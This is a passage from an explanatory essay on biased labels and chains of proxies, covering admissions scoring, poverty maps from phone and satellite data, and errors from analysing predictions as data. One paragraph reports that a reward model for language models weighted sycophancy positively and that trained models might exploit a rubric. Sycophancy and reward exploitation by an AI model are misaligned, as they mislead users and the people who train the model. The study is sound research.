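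They derived a formula for how much of the bias such a model inherits. Take an application and make two versions that differ only in gender cues, such as the name and pronouns. Let *G* be the average amount by which a model scores the male version above the female one. Suppose the altered labels add *b* points to men's scores on average and take *b* points from women's. Then

*G*(altered labels) = *G*(original labels) + 2*b* × *D*

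where *D* is the average difference between the two versions in the probability, judged from the model's features, that the applicant is a man. If the features reveal nothing about gender, *D* is 0 and the model inherits none of the bias. If changing the cues makes a certain woman look like a certain man, *D* is 1 and the model inherits all of it. The formula assumes that, among applicants of the same gender, the error in the label is unrelated to the contents of the application.

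For the embeddings in the study, *D* was 0.91 and *G* with the original labels was −0.64 points. When *b* is 1, the model should therefore favour male versions by −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points. A different embedding model had a *D* of 0.67 and passed on correspondingly less of the bias.

The researchers then selected the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As *b* rose to 2.5, the share of women among them fell almost to zero. The average original score of those selected also fell, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women.

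Three common remedies had drawbacks:

- Redaction replaces names, pronouns and other gendered words with neutral ones before computing the embeddings. A model could still identify gender from the redacted materials with an AUC of 81.3 percent.
- Orthogonalisation adjusts the embeddings so that none of their numbers correlates with gender. This pushes the selection towards the same proportions of men and women as in the applicant pool, even if one group is better qualified, and it selected applicants with lower original scores than the researchers' own method did.
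- Marginalisation averages a model's scores for the male and female versions of each application. This removes the difference between the versions, but it admitted substantially fewer women than the researchers' method. The original preference for female cues seems to have made up for relevant facts missing from the embeddings, and averaging removed it.

### Scoring applications against a rubric

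Isley and colleagues proposed selecting the information that should count instead of trying to remove everything else. With the programme's admissions staff, they drew up a rubric of 396 measures. Most came from transcripts, such as grades in microeconomics. Others covered the strength of recommendation letters, the clarity of essays and the time an applicant had spent working in different sectors. A language model read each application and filled in the measures. A simple statistical model then predicted the admissions score from the completed measures, called *rubric embeddings*.

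The measures predicted gender with an AUC of only 61.7 percent. Models that used them scored male and female versions of an application almost the same, however much bias the researchers had added to the labels. These models also selected the groups with the highest original scores and the most even balance of men and women.

The errors followed the pattern in the theorem. Models with text embeddings, alone or combined with the rubric, predicted the altered scores more accurately, while models with only the rubric did better on the original scores. A builder who had only the altered scores for testing would therefore have chosen a model that predicted the original scores less accurately.

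This comparison favored the rubric. The researchers treated the officers' original scores as the truth, and they had based the rubric on the officers' scoring guide and revised it when an early model disagreed sharply with the officers. The rubric therefore probably contained most of what determined the true score. In many applications, experts will know less about what determines the property.

The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the exercise with the first-year grades of students who enrolled in 2024, raising men's grades and lowering women's in the training data. The rubric models again selected students with higher actual grades than the embedding models did. This test covers only people who were admitted and chose to enrol.

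The rubric protects much less against bias in something it measures. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric recorded these subjects, so the rubric-based models learned to overvalue them. These models still scored male and female versions of an application almost equally, and they selected more women than the embedding models did. But as the reward grew, the original scores of the applicants they selected fell, eventually below those of the applicants the embedding models selected.

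A test that changes only names and pronouns would miss this error. An employer could have the same problem if its managers gave too little credit for experience that women are more likely to have. The experience would be a legitimate item in a rubric, but a model trained on the biased labels would give it too little weight.

Writing a rubric also takes time and expertise. When the researchers used random subsets of the features in their rubric models, the quality of the selected group declined as the number of features fell, although the difference between male and female versions stayed near zero.

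### Other datasets and language models

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, also found that label bias does more damage when a model's features reveal group membership. They changed some positive labels to negative for members of a disadvantaged group in seven datasets often used to study fairness. They changed labels only in the data used to develop the models, not in the test data. They mainly measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a positive label whom the model correctly identifies. The table shows four of their results.

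| Prediction and groups | AUC for identifying the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% of labels changed | Gap, all labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, men and women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Disease on a chest X-ray, men and women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| No reoffending, white and Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

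In the income data, removing the features most closely related to gender weakened the effect of the changed labels. But biased labels can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. In the employment and reoffending data, the models could not easily distinguish the groups, and the changed labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups.

The study also tested whether more training cases help when their labels are biased. When a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were changed, leaving that group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. Most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence that leaving the group out is better. However, it suggests that adding people from a neglected group may achieve little if their labels are wrong.

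A similar problem arises when developers train language models on judgements about which of two answers is better. A *reward model* learns to predict these judgements, and its scores then guide further training. The judgements are a proxy for good behaviour, and they can reward flattery or stereotypes. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric of 329 items based on the principles the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and used 89 of the items to build reward models.

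In one experiment, a language model recommended to a person either an occupation held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers changed a growing share of the judgements to favour the stereotypical choice. Standard reward models passed this bias on to the language models trained with them, which also recommended films in a more stereotyped way. Rubric-based reward models passed on little of it. One rubric item measured whether an answer treated people differently by gender, but no item recorded which gender benefited, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

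The rubric also let the researchers see that a reward model fitted to judgements by Google's Gemma 3 gave positive weight to *sycophancy* (changing an assessment to suit the user's opinion), although the principles discourage it. When they replaced this weight with a penalty, the trained model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. Gaebler and colleagues caution that the rubric does not directly control behaviour it leaves out. They also trained their models on answers selected from a fixed set, and models trained with stronger methods might learn to exploit the rubric.

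### Choosing features without seeing the property

The sign condition requires two covariances, but only one can be calculated from the training data. An analyst can calculate how policing relates to re-arrest among people of the same age and record, but not how it relates to offending, because offending isn't measured in either the training data or the test data.

A rubric doesn't avoid the problem, because experts have to decide which facts are relevant to the property. If they share the labellers' prejudices, they may include the features that carry the bias.

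Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest recording the property for a small group of people. Even a sample too small to train a model may show which features improve predictions of the property. If no sample is available, they recommend simulating the property under a range of plausible assumptions and being especially cautious about features with no direct bearing on the risk. Another approach, used in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), is to model the link between label and property explicitly, but this also requires assumptions about that link.

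For crime, even a small sample is hard to obtain, because many offences are never noticed. Suppose one analyst believes that some districts have many arrests mainly because they have more crime, and another believes it is mainly because they have more police. The same arrest records could fit both explanations, but the first analyst would have reason to keep location in the model and the second would have reason to remove it. To choose between them, a court would need evidence about how the police work in those districts.

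## What happens when a proxy stands for another proxy?

An arrest is one step away from the crime it stands for, but in other fields several steps separate a model's predictions from the property of interest. In a *chain of proxies*, each quantity stands for the next, and only the last is what people want to know. For example, a reward model's scores stand for people's judgements, which stand for good behaviour.

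Poverty research contains some of the clearest examples of one proxy standing for another. Governments and aid agencies need to know where poor people live, but household surveys are expensive. *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016) reports that 14 African countries ran no survey between 2000 and 2010 that analysts could use to calculate national poverty figures. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate poverty from existing data, such as phone records and satellite images.

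### From phone records to poverty

Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, used records from Rwanda's largest mobile network. They surveyed 856 randomly chosen subscribers by phone and, with their consent, linked the answers to their call records. They then turned each person's records into several thousand numbers describing, for example, when and where the person made calls and to how many contacts. They used a statistical method to drop the numbers that did not help predict wealth.

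The label was a wealth index. The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug, who examined the study's supplementary material, reports that the index combined answers to eight questions about whether the household had electricity, a refrigerator, a radio, a television, a bicycle or a motor scooter, and how many people and how many children lived there. The index is the *first principal component* of the answers, a weighted sum with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between households as possible.

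The researchers chose these questions partly because people could answer them quickly by phone. The answers also correlated with a broader asset index from the Demographic and Health Survey (DHS), a household survey that many developing countries run. That index stands for a household's long-term wealth, and a lack of wealth stands for poverty.

| Link | What the researchers checked | What they assumed |
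|---|---|---|
| Phone records to short index | A correlation of 0.68 among the 856 people | The network's other 1.5 million subscribers are similar |
| Short index to broader index | How well each question correlated with the broader index | The eight answers keep what matters in the broader index |
| Broader index to wealth | No new check; they cited earlier research | Households that own these things are wealthy in general |
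| Wealth to poverty | No check; they counted people with the lowest index scores as poor | Lack of wealth is the kind of poverty that matters for policy |

Blumenstock and his co-authors also tested the first two links together. They averaged the predictions for each of Rwanda's 30 districts and compared them with a wealth index from a government survey of 12,792 households. The correlation was 0.92 for the districts and 0.79 for 492 smaller areas, each about the size of a village.

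These figures are higher than the 0.68 for individuals partly because random errors cancel out in an average, though errors shared by a whole district do not. If people in a remote district make few calls for reasons unrelated to money, the model may underestimate the wealth of everyone there, and therefore the district's average. The government index was also based on what households owned, so even a perfect match could not reveal a gap between owning things and being well off.

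Blumenstock and colleagues then mapped predicted wealth in each of the country's 2,148 cells, its smallest administrative units, and even among groups of 5 to 15 subscribers. The most detailed maps add the most to what a government already knows, but they are also the hardest to check. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could verify these estimates directly, because no other data were detailed enough.

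### Correlation is not transitive

Predictions that track the index don't necessarily track poverty, even if the index does. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves how far correlation can fail to carry over in such a chain.

Let *A* be the prediction, *B* the index and *C* the property of interest. Suppose *A* and *B* have a correlation of *a*, and *B* and *C* have a correlation of *b*. We can rescale all three to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *A* and *C* then each consist of a part that follows *B* and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with *B*:

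*A* = *aB* + √(1 − *a*²) *U*

*C* = *bB* + √(1 − *b*²) *V*

The leftovers *U* and *V* also have a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two equations and taking the average gives

corr(*A*, *C*) = *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) × corr(*U*, *V*)

Suppose a model's predictions have correlation *a* with a measured target, and the target has correlation *b* with the property it stands for. The parts of the predictions and the property that the target doesn't linearly predict can have any correlation from −1 to 1, so the correlation between the predictions and the property can lie anywhere within √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) of *ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, *ab* is 0.49 and the square root is 0.51, so the predictions could have any correlation with the property from −0.02 to 1.

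A proxy for another proxy can be useless even when each correlates fairly strongly with what it stands for. Suppose a wealth index depends equally on a household's standard of living and its distance from the electricity grid, and the two are unrelated. The index will have a correlation of 0.71 in magnitude with each. Now suppose a model predicts the index from phone records that reflect only how close people live to the grid. Its predictions will also have a correlation of 0.71 with the index, but none with the standard of living.

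This also happens in real data. A column published by Good Morning America describes an analysis of batting records from the New York Yankees. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to hit more home runs. But triples and home runs were negatively correlated. Fast runners hit triples and powerful batters hit home runs, and both kinds of player get plenty of hits.

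If the leftovers are uncorrelated, the second term disappears and the correlations multiply. Three links with a correlation of 0.8 each then give an overall correlation of 0.51, and four give 0.41. *When is correlation transitive* also proves that the product is the average result for two links if the three variables are otherwise random, so the product is a reasonable first guess when nothing else is known.

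Multiplying the correlations along a chain of proxies still doesn't guarantee the correlation between its two ends. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two variables, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees. Three such links could add up to 111 degrees, giving the two ends a correlation of −0.35. If the links are equally strong, each must have a correlation above 0.71 in a chain of two links, or above 0.87 in a chain of three, to guarantee that the ends are positively correlated.

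In the Rwandan example, the predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the short index. Suppose, using invented figures, that the short index had a correlation of 0.9 with the broader one, and the broader one had a correlation of 0.6 with household consumption. If the correlations multiply, the predictions have a correlation of 0.37 with consumption. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.59 to 1.

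Even these limits hold only if all the correlations describe the same population. Often, each correlation comes from a different study. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) considers this situation. An asset index might track consumption well across a whole country but poorly among people who own phones. The national correlation would then give the wrong limits for a model of phone owners.

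In poverty research, a model can predict an index from where people live without measuring what they need. Blumenstock and his co-authors note that their strong correlations in Rwanda came partly from stark differences between cities and countryside, although the correlations persisted within each. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared national, urban and rural samples in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire. Phone-based predictions correlated with an asset index at 0.44 to 0.60 in the national samples, 0.33 to 0.51 in the urban ones and 0.32 to 0.37 in the rural ones.

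Correlations should fall somewhat within cities or within the countryside, because people in each differ less from one another than people across the whole country do. The decline therefore doesn't prove that the national models mainly detect location. But a programme choosing among rural households should judge a model by its correlation in rural areas.

### Night lights as an intermediate target

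A proxy in the middle of a chain does less damage if a later step can correct its errors. Jean and his co-authors used an area's brightness at night as such a proxy. Satellites record brightness for the whole world, whereas a typical household survey covers only hundreds of locations. Brightness is a rough proxy for economic activity, but it barely distinguishes between very poor areas because they emit so little light. It also can't be used to tell a crowded poor area from a thinly populated rich one.

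The method had three steps:

1. The researchers took a neural network that had already learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs.
2. They trained it to estimate an area's brightness at night from a satellite image taken by day. In the process, the network learned to detect features such as roads, urban areas, farmland and water.
3. They set the brightness estimates aside and kept the list of numbers with which the network summarised each daytime image. They then fitted a regression from these numbers to survey data on household spending or assets.

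The satellite model's final labels came from surveys, so the regression could give little weight to a feature that predicted brightness but not spending. Night lights could still limit the model, because the regression could not use a feature that the network had never learned to detect. In the phone study, the short index was the final label, so no later step could correct it.

Jean and colleagues tested several parts of this chain. In each of four countries, the predictions explained 37 to 55 percent of the variation in average spending between survey clusters, areas about the size of a village or city ward. Across five countries, they explained 55 to 75 percent of the variation in asset wealth. When the researchers matched images to the wrong places and retrained the model, it did far worse in all 1,000 attempts.

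The researchers also investigated why assets were easier to predict than spending. The asset surveys were larger, and some assets, such as roofs, might be directly visible from above. They therefore built an asset index from the same Ugandan survey that had recorded spending. They concluded that the difference probably came from what the two labels measured, not from the surveys or the visible roofs.

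The researchers assumed, without testing it, that reported spending was a sound measure of living standards. They also couldn't tell whether the method distinguished richer from poorer households within a cluster, because the surveys gave every household in a cluster the same coordinates. Researchers who use such predictions as data in their own analyses face further statistical errors.

Accuracy also fell near the international poverty line, where it matters most for anti-poverty programmes. The Center for Global Development's *Can We Measure Poverty from Outer Space* (2016) reports that the share of variation explained dropped to about 10 percent among clusters near the line. The share was 19 percent for a model trained in Malawi and applied to Nigeria. The blog post also makes a crude estimate of how often such predictions would correctly classify clusters as poor or not poor, by adding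 random noise to real survey data from Tanzania. A measure that explained 55 percent of the variation classified about 75 percent of clusters correctly, but closer to 60 percent near the poverty line. The post concludes that the predictions are useful for research but not yet accurate enough for targeting social programmes.

### Which poverty?

The asset index and spending are two of many proxies for poverty. Aiken and colleagues used phone records to predict six measures of well-being in surveys from Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. *Supplemental Appendix*, by Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, defines each measure. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations between predicted and recorded values. Not every survey included every measure.

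| Measure | What it is based on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional poverty | Lack of money, education and basic services | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| Asset index | Ownership of items such as televisions and motorcycles | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Consumption | Spending per person per day on food, housing and other goods | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Mental health | Answers to a questionnaire about symptoms of depression | 0.01 to 0.23 |
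| Food security | Variety of diet, frequency of meals and going without food | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Monthly income | A single reported figure, or the sum of reported earnings | −0.01 to 0.03 |

A model that finds people with few possessions may therefore be of little help in finding people who are short of food. The researchers conclude that phone data predict long-term poverty better than they predict conditions that change quickly, which an agency responding to a failed harvest needs to know about.

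Phone records may contain information about income despite the low figures. In Malawi, people reported their household's total income for the previous month in answer to one question. Such answers may be a poor measure of what a household earns, and a model can't predict their random errors. The figures could be low because true income is only weakly related to reported income, to phone records, or to both.

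Given enough data, a model trained on consumption should track consumption at least as well as a model trained on assets from the same phone records. The range of 0.09 to 0.54 for the consumption models is therefore a rough ceiling on how well asset predictions in these surveys could track consumption. A headline correlation of 0.59 with assets would mislead an agency interested in consumption.

### Prediction and measurement

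In 2022, Mussgnug argued that researchers overlook these gaps more easily when they treat a measurement problem as a prediction problem, which he calls *predictive reframing*. The argument has five steps:

1. Agencies want to know how poor people are in places that lack recent surveys. This is a measurement problem.
2. Developers train and test their model on places that have survey results. The model estimates figures that are already in the data, so "prediction" is a fair description of this stage.
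3. When an agency uses the model elsewhere, there is no recorded figure to compare with the output. Developers still call the output a prediction, now of the figure that a survey would have produced.
4. A prediction of this kind is good if it matches the survey's metric. Whether the metric is a suitable measure of poverty is no longer part of the task.
5. Developers nevertheless present the model as a solution to the original measurement problem.

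Mussgnug thinks a model can therefore make good predictions but bad measurements without its developers noticing. The Rwandan study partly supports this account, because readers have to consult the supplement to learn what the index contains.

Mussgnug also cites the satellite study as an example, but it fits less well. Jean and his co-authors explain that they use "predict" to mean estimating a property that nobody directly observes, which is close to what Mussgnug means by measurement. They also warn that an asset index cannot be used directly to construct standard poverty figures, and report results for spending too. Researchers can evidently use the word "prediction" and still discuss what their labels measure.

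Mussgnug argues that it may not be enough for developers to test whether the model reproduces the metric while economists separately judge whether the metric is a good measure of poverty. Developers, he says, often fail to tell others that the second check is necessary, and have little incentive to draw attention to the limits of their work. He adds that a model could pass both checks and still fail, because its remaining errors might be related to poverty.

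This second reply is correct, and the formula for correlations shows why. The two checks establish *a* and *b*, but not how the leftovers are related. The leftovers can also make the model more accurate than the survey. Suppose a survey's list of possessions suits city dwellers but omits livestock, and satellite images show grazing land. The model's estimate for a herding region may then be closer to the truth than the survey's figure, even though a test against the survey would count the difference as an error.

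But the reply shows only that developers need a third check, comparing the predictions themselves with other evidence of poverty. They could add it without changing how they describe their models.

Mussgnug would prefer developers to treat the models as measuring instruments. People may set a watch by an atomic clock, but they say the watch measures time, not that it predicts what the atomic clock would show. Treating a poverty model the same way would make its developers responsible for whether it measures poverty. One risk is that officials may trust the model's output more if it is called a measurement instead of a prediction.

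### When poverty means whatever the index measures

In *AI Operationalism*, Mussgnug thinks researchers keep writing "poverty" when they mean a particular index partly because the habit is useful to them. Others have blamed carelessness or a lack of training in measurement, which Mussgnug accepts as part of the explanation.

The term comes from *operationalism*, a view associated with the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. A few years earlier, the psychologist Edwin Boring had written that intelligence is what the tests test. *AI operationalism*, by contrast, is the practice of letting one measure stand for a concept for the time being because it is convenient. Mussgnug does not believe that machine learning researchers deny that poverty exists apart from their index.

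The DHS wealth index is convenient because it is freely available and easy to predict from phone records and satellite images. According to Mussgnug, it is much less common in policymaking than in machine learning, and it has drawbacks there. Its values are not comparable between countries or over time, and a statistical procedure determines how much each possession counts. The index also changes slowly, while models that predict it are attractive mainly because they could provide frequent updates. Calling the index "poverty" makes the predictions look relevant to policy without an argument that they are.

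Mussgnug gives two reasons to think that equating the concept with the measure is more than carelessness. Researchers seem to do it most often when the measure's relevance is doubtful, and less often when they predict an established poverty metric. They could also avoid it without any expertise in the theory of poverty, by writing that they predict the DHS wealth index.

The first reason would be strong evidence if it rested on a count of papers, but Mussgnug relies on selected examples. The second could have a more ordinary explanation, since "poverty" is shorter and more familiar to readers than the name of an index. The same wording can attract readers and make the work look relevant, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Mussgnug does not claim that researchers planned the effect.

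The practice can do harm whatever its cause. If "poverty" means the index, people who object that the index leaves out debt or hunger appear to be talking about something else. Affected communities also find it harder to see and dispute the choice of what to count. Mussgnug allows that such provisional definitions can help a new field get started, if researchers state them openly and keep them limited.

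The 2026 study of four countries, co-written by Blumenstock, is a better example to follow. It first examines which measures of well-being phone data can predict, and the answer for assets differs from the answer for food security.

### Kitchen scales and atomic clocks

One could defend chains of proxies by arguing that all measurement depends on them. In a traditional thermometer, the height of a column of liquid stands for the liquid's temperature, which stands for the patient's temperature. Tal agrees that people never record exactly the quantity they want to know.

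Tal's example is the kilogram, whose definition depends on the Planck constant, the speed of light and the frequency of an ideal caesium atom. A kitchen scale that compared flour with these constants directly would be very complex and expensive. Manufacturers instead calibrate scales to a standard metal weight, which comes at the end of a long chain of approximations. Tal argues that such a chain works if the relationships between its steps are stable and well enough known, even though the quantities differ.

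The links in physical measurement are also far stronger than those in poverty research. If two links each have a correlation of 0.999, the first and last variables must have a correlation of at least 0.996, even if the parts of them that the middle variable doesn't explain are perfectly opposed. A chain of links that strong can be long and still reliable.

A measurement can correlate perfectly with the true value and still be systematically wrong, as when a scale reads 10 percent too heavy. Laboratories therefore track systematic errors as well as correlation. When they calibrate an ordinary clock against one of the world's best atomic clocks, they include the atomic clock's estimated error in the ordinary clock's stated accuracy. If they only checked that the two clocks agreed, they would miss the error passed on from the atomic clock. There are more than a dozen of these atomic clocks,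 and they run at slightly different rates. After correction, clocks calibrated against different ones give consistent times, which is evidence that the corrections are right.

Poverty models do worse by these standards. Blumenstock (2018) found phone-based models "relatively brittle" and reported that a model trained in one country could not estimate people's characteristics in another. Satellite models transfer better between countries, but the drop to 19 percent from Malawi to Nigeria shows that they are not reliably stable either. A kitchen scale that needed recalibrating in every country would still be usable wherever someone had a standard weight. The closest equivalent for poverty models is a household survey, which the models are meant to replace.

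A small survey may be enough for the first link. In the four-country study, accuracy improved quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed and more slowly after that. The phone survey in Rwanda cost $12,000, compared with more than $1 million for a typical national household survey.

The last link, between the index and poverty, needs different evidence. Some infections cause no fever, so a more precise thermometer would not help a doctor detect them. Similarly, a larger phone survey would not show how well the eight-question index tracks poverty. Mussgnug found no validation of the index in the Rwandan study. Without one, nobody can give a margin of error for the map of 2,148 cells as a measure of poverty.

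## What goes wrong when predictions are used as if they were data?

Researchers can use a published map of predicted wealth to study other questions, such as whether villages near a new road became richer. They often treat each predicted value as if a survey had recorded it. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, call this *inference with predicted data* and list fifty examples. Demographers predict causes of death from interviews with caregivers, geneticists predict gene activity from DNA, and political scientists predict voters' race from their surnames. The practice is attractive because surveys are becoming more expensive and fewer people answer them.

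### A shifted target and false precision

Replacing outcomes with predictions can change the quantity an analysis estimates and can make the margin of error too small. Salerno and colleagues show both problems in a simulation where the outcome is the sum of ten unrelated factors, A to J, plus noise. All eleven parts vary by the same amount. The researcher wants to estimate the slope, which is how much the outcome rises when factor A rises by one unit. The true slope is 1.

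They trained four models on different sets of factors and analysed each model's predictions instead of the outcome. The table shows the results that the best possible predictions from each set would give, and the four models' results followed the same pattern. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate.

| Factors given to the model | Variation in the outcome explained | Slope for factor A | Standard error |
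|---|---|---|---|
| A to J | 91% | 1 | 5% too small |
| A and B | 18% | 1 | 68% too small |
| B to J | 82% | 0 | 5% too small |
| B and C | 18% | 0 | 55% too small |

The model with factors B to J explains 82 percent of the variation, but its predictions can't vary with A, which it omits, so the slope for A is 0. The model with only A and B is far less accurate but gives the right slope. Accuracy measures how close the predictions are to the outcome overall, while an analysis may depend on one small part of the outcome. In real data, a missing factor is usually correlated with others in the model, so omitting it is more likely to distort the slope than to reduce it to 0.

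Standard errors calculated from predictions are too small because predictions leave out the variation that the model couldn't explain, so predicted outcomes lie closer to a fitted line than real ones do. Adding more predictions from the same model makes this worse, since it narrows the margin of error around an estimate that may be wrong.

Florida's voter files record voters' self-reported race, so predictions can be checked against it. Salerno and colleagues assigned each voter the most likely race for their surname and calculated turnout in the 2008 election. Their estimates were 1.0 percentage point too low for white voters and 0.1 points too low for Black voters, which shrank the turnout gap between the two groups by a quarter, from 3.3 points to 2.5.

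Even a simple prediction can distort results when it is used as data. Body mass index in effect predicts body fat from height and weight, but it doesn't distinguish fat from muscle. When researchers defined obesity by body mass index instead of by scans that measure fat, the estimated associations of obesity with age, sex and race changed in size or direction.

### Shrinkage toward the mean

Models that minimise their average error tend to avoid extreme predictions. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) gives the example of a satellite image of a place that appears to score 80 on a wealth index. If the training data contain thousands of places that score about 70 and only one that scores 80, a prediction closer to 70 is safer.

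We can work out how much this matters for a model that explains half the variance in wealth. Let *W* be a place's true wealth and *f* its predicted wealth, and suppose the average of both is 50. Suppose also that the predictions are calibrated, so that places with a prediction of 60 have an average true wealth of 60. It follows that Cov(*f*, *W*) equals Var(*f*). The slope of the line that best predicts *f* from *W* is then

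*k* = Cov(*f*, *W*) / Var(*W*) = Var(*f*) / Var(*W*) = 0.5

The last ratio is the share of the variance that the model explains. If the relationship is a straight line, places with a true wealth of 60 have an average prediction of 55, and those with a true wealth of 70 have an average of 60, so a true difference of 10 shows up as 5. This shrinkage is consistent with the model's calibration, which concerns the true wealth of places with a given prediction, not the predictions for places with a given true wealth.

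Shrinkage also makes predictions undercount poor places. Suppose true and predicted wealth both follow a bell curve and the poverty line is one standard deviation below the average. About 16 percent of places are then poor, but only 8 percent have a prediction below the line.

Now suppose that a programme raised wealth by 10 points in a randomly chosen set of places. Pettersson and colleagues prove that the estimated effect will be *k* times the true one, or 5 points here. Their proof also assumes that the programme changes the predictions only by changing wealth, so that places with the same true wealth have the same average prediction with or without the programme. A programme that paid for metal roofs could violate this assumption, because the new roofs would appear in satellite images even if the households were otherwise no richer, and the estimate could be too high. If people put their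 extra money in the bank, the images might not change, and the estimate could be close to zero.

When the assumption holds, researchers can recover the true effect by dividing the estimate by *k*. They can calculate *k* from surveyed places that the map's developers kept out of training, so they need no new survey. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the standard error, which was too small for an effect on true wealth. Pettersson and colleagues also developed a method that corrects by different amounts at different levels of wealth. In tests with African survey data, both methods reduced the shrinkage, and the second almost removed it.

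### How large the errors are in satellite data

In *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?*, Proctor, Carleton and colleagues (2025) ran 115 standardised experiments on different social and natural variables. On average, predictions from satellite images explained roughly half the variation in measurements made on the ground, including 55 percent for both female literacy and bird diversity.

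Proctor, Carleton and Sum, in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, examined how such errors affect later analyses. For 40,000 one-kilometre squares across the United States, they used both satellite predictions and more reliable measurements of six variables, including income, forest cover and road length. They also added temperature and rainfall. For 40 pairs of variables, they ran a regression with the reliable measurements, then reran it with one variable replaced by its predictions.

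A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95 percent of samples, but on average, more than three-quarters of the intervals based on predictions missed the coefficient that the reliable measurements gave. Each regression used 28,000 squares, which made the intervals so narrow that even a modest bias was enough to cause a miss. The median error in the coefficient was 10 percent when the predictions were the outcome and 23 percent when they were the explanatory variable. The coefficient had the right sign 99 percent of the time, but for some pairs the error exceeded 100 percent.

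Shrinkage alone explained little of this bias. Let *x* be the explanatory variable, and let *u* be the part of the predicted outcome that does not follow the true outcome. Then, on average,

estimated slope = *k* × true slope + Cov(*x*, *u*) / Var(*x*)

The last term appears when the prediction errors are related to *x*. Suppose a model's training data contain few roads in dense forest, so the model predicts too little forest near every road. A researcher who uses its predictions will overestimate how much forest is lost to roads. Such errors caused most of the bias in the study, and dividing by *k* doesn't remove that bias.

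The researchers also re-analysed published evaluations of real policies. Pollution monitors had shown that an American programme to limit nitrogen oxides reduced fine particles in the air by 1.03 micrograms per cubic metre. With satellite-based pollution figures, the estimated reduction was about half as large, mainly because of shrinkage.

In Brazil, the error went in the opposite direction. In 2008 the government blacklisted some municipalities for stricter enforcement against deforestation. According to the government's satellite data, this cut deforestation by 0.50 percentage points. But those data omit cleared patches smaller than 6.25 hectares, and people in the blacklisted areas responded by clearing smaller patches. The effect estimated from finer satellite data was more than 20 percent smaller. The policy changed the share of deforestation that the government's data captured, which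 violates the assumption behind dividing by *k*.

### Images as effects of the outcome

*Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) traces much of the bias to the direction of cause and effect. Burning a field changes its satellite image, so it is reasonable to expect burnt fields to look alike in different places. It is less reasonable to expect fields that look alike to have the same chance of being burnt, because that chance also depends on how common burning is in each place.

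In an invented example, a program flags 80 percent of burnt fields and 10 percent of unburnt ones. Its developers work in a region where farmers burn half the fields, so a flagged field there has an 89 percent chance of being burnt and an unflagged one 18 percent. Researchers then use these probabilities as the outcome in a trial that pays some farmers not to burn.

| | Without payment | With payment | Difference |
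|---|---|---|---|
| Fields burnt | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Fields flagged | 45% | 31% | 14 points |
| Average predicted chance of burning | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The predictions show only half the true effect. Among farmers who receive the payment, a flagged field actually has a 77 percent chance of being burnt, and an unflagged one has a 9 percent chance. The researchers can correct the estimate by dividing the 14-point difference in flags by 0.7, the difference between the flagging rates for burnt fields (80 percent) and unburnt fields (10 percent). This gives the correct 20 points if burnt and unburnt fields look the same in the training region as in the trial, and if the payment affects the images only through how much farmers burn.

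Rambachan and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a real trial of such payments, in which surveyors had visited a random selection of fields. The satellite labels implied that the payments reduced burning by 7.9 percentage points. Among the visited fields, unburnt ones were labelled unburnt only 53 percentage points more often than burnt ones, so the corrected estimate was a reduction of 14.8 points. Its standard error was 8.4 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 30 points.

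The mistake is worse when the image reveals nothing about burning. The best prediction is then the same for every field, so the researchers will find an effect of exactly zero with a tiny margin of error, whatever the payments achieved. Rambachan and colleagues prove that when images are more complex than a yes-or-no flag, the bias can go in either direction and even reverse the sign of the effect. The regressions by Proctor, Carleton and Sum suggest that reversals are rare in practice, though those were not trials.

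Rambachan and colleagues found the method they criticise in about half of the papers in leading economics journals between 2015 and 2024 that used satellite images or similar data to measure outcomes. They tested their alternative on a trial of a new payment system for anti-poverty programmes in India. Even after they deleted the poverty figures for every village that had received the system, their estimates were close to those from the full data.

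### Language models as annotators

Social scientists now use language models to label texts, for example to record whether a complaint accuses an official of wrongdoing. These labels are predictions of what a careful expert would have written. As with satellite images, high accuracy does not guarantee that an analysis based on the predictions will be correct.

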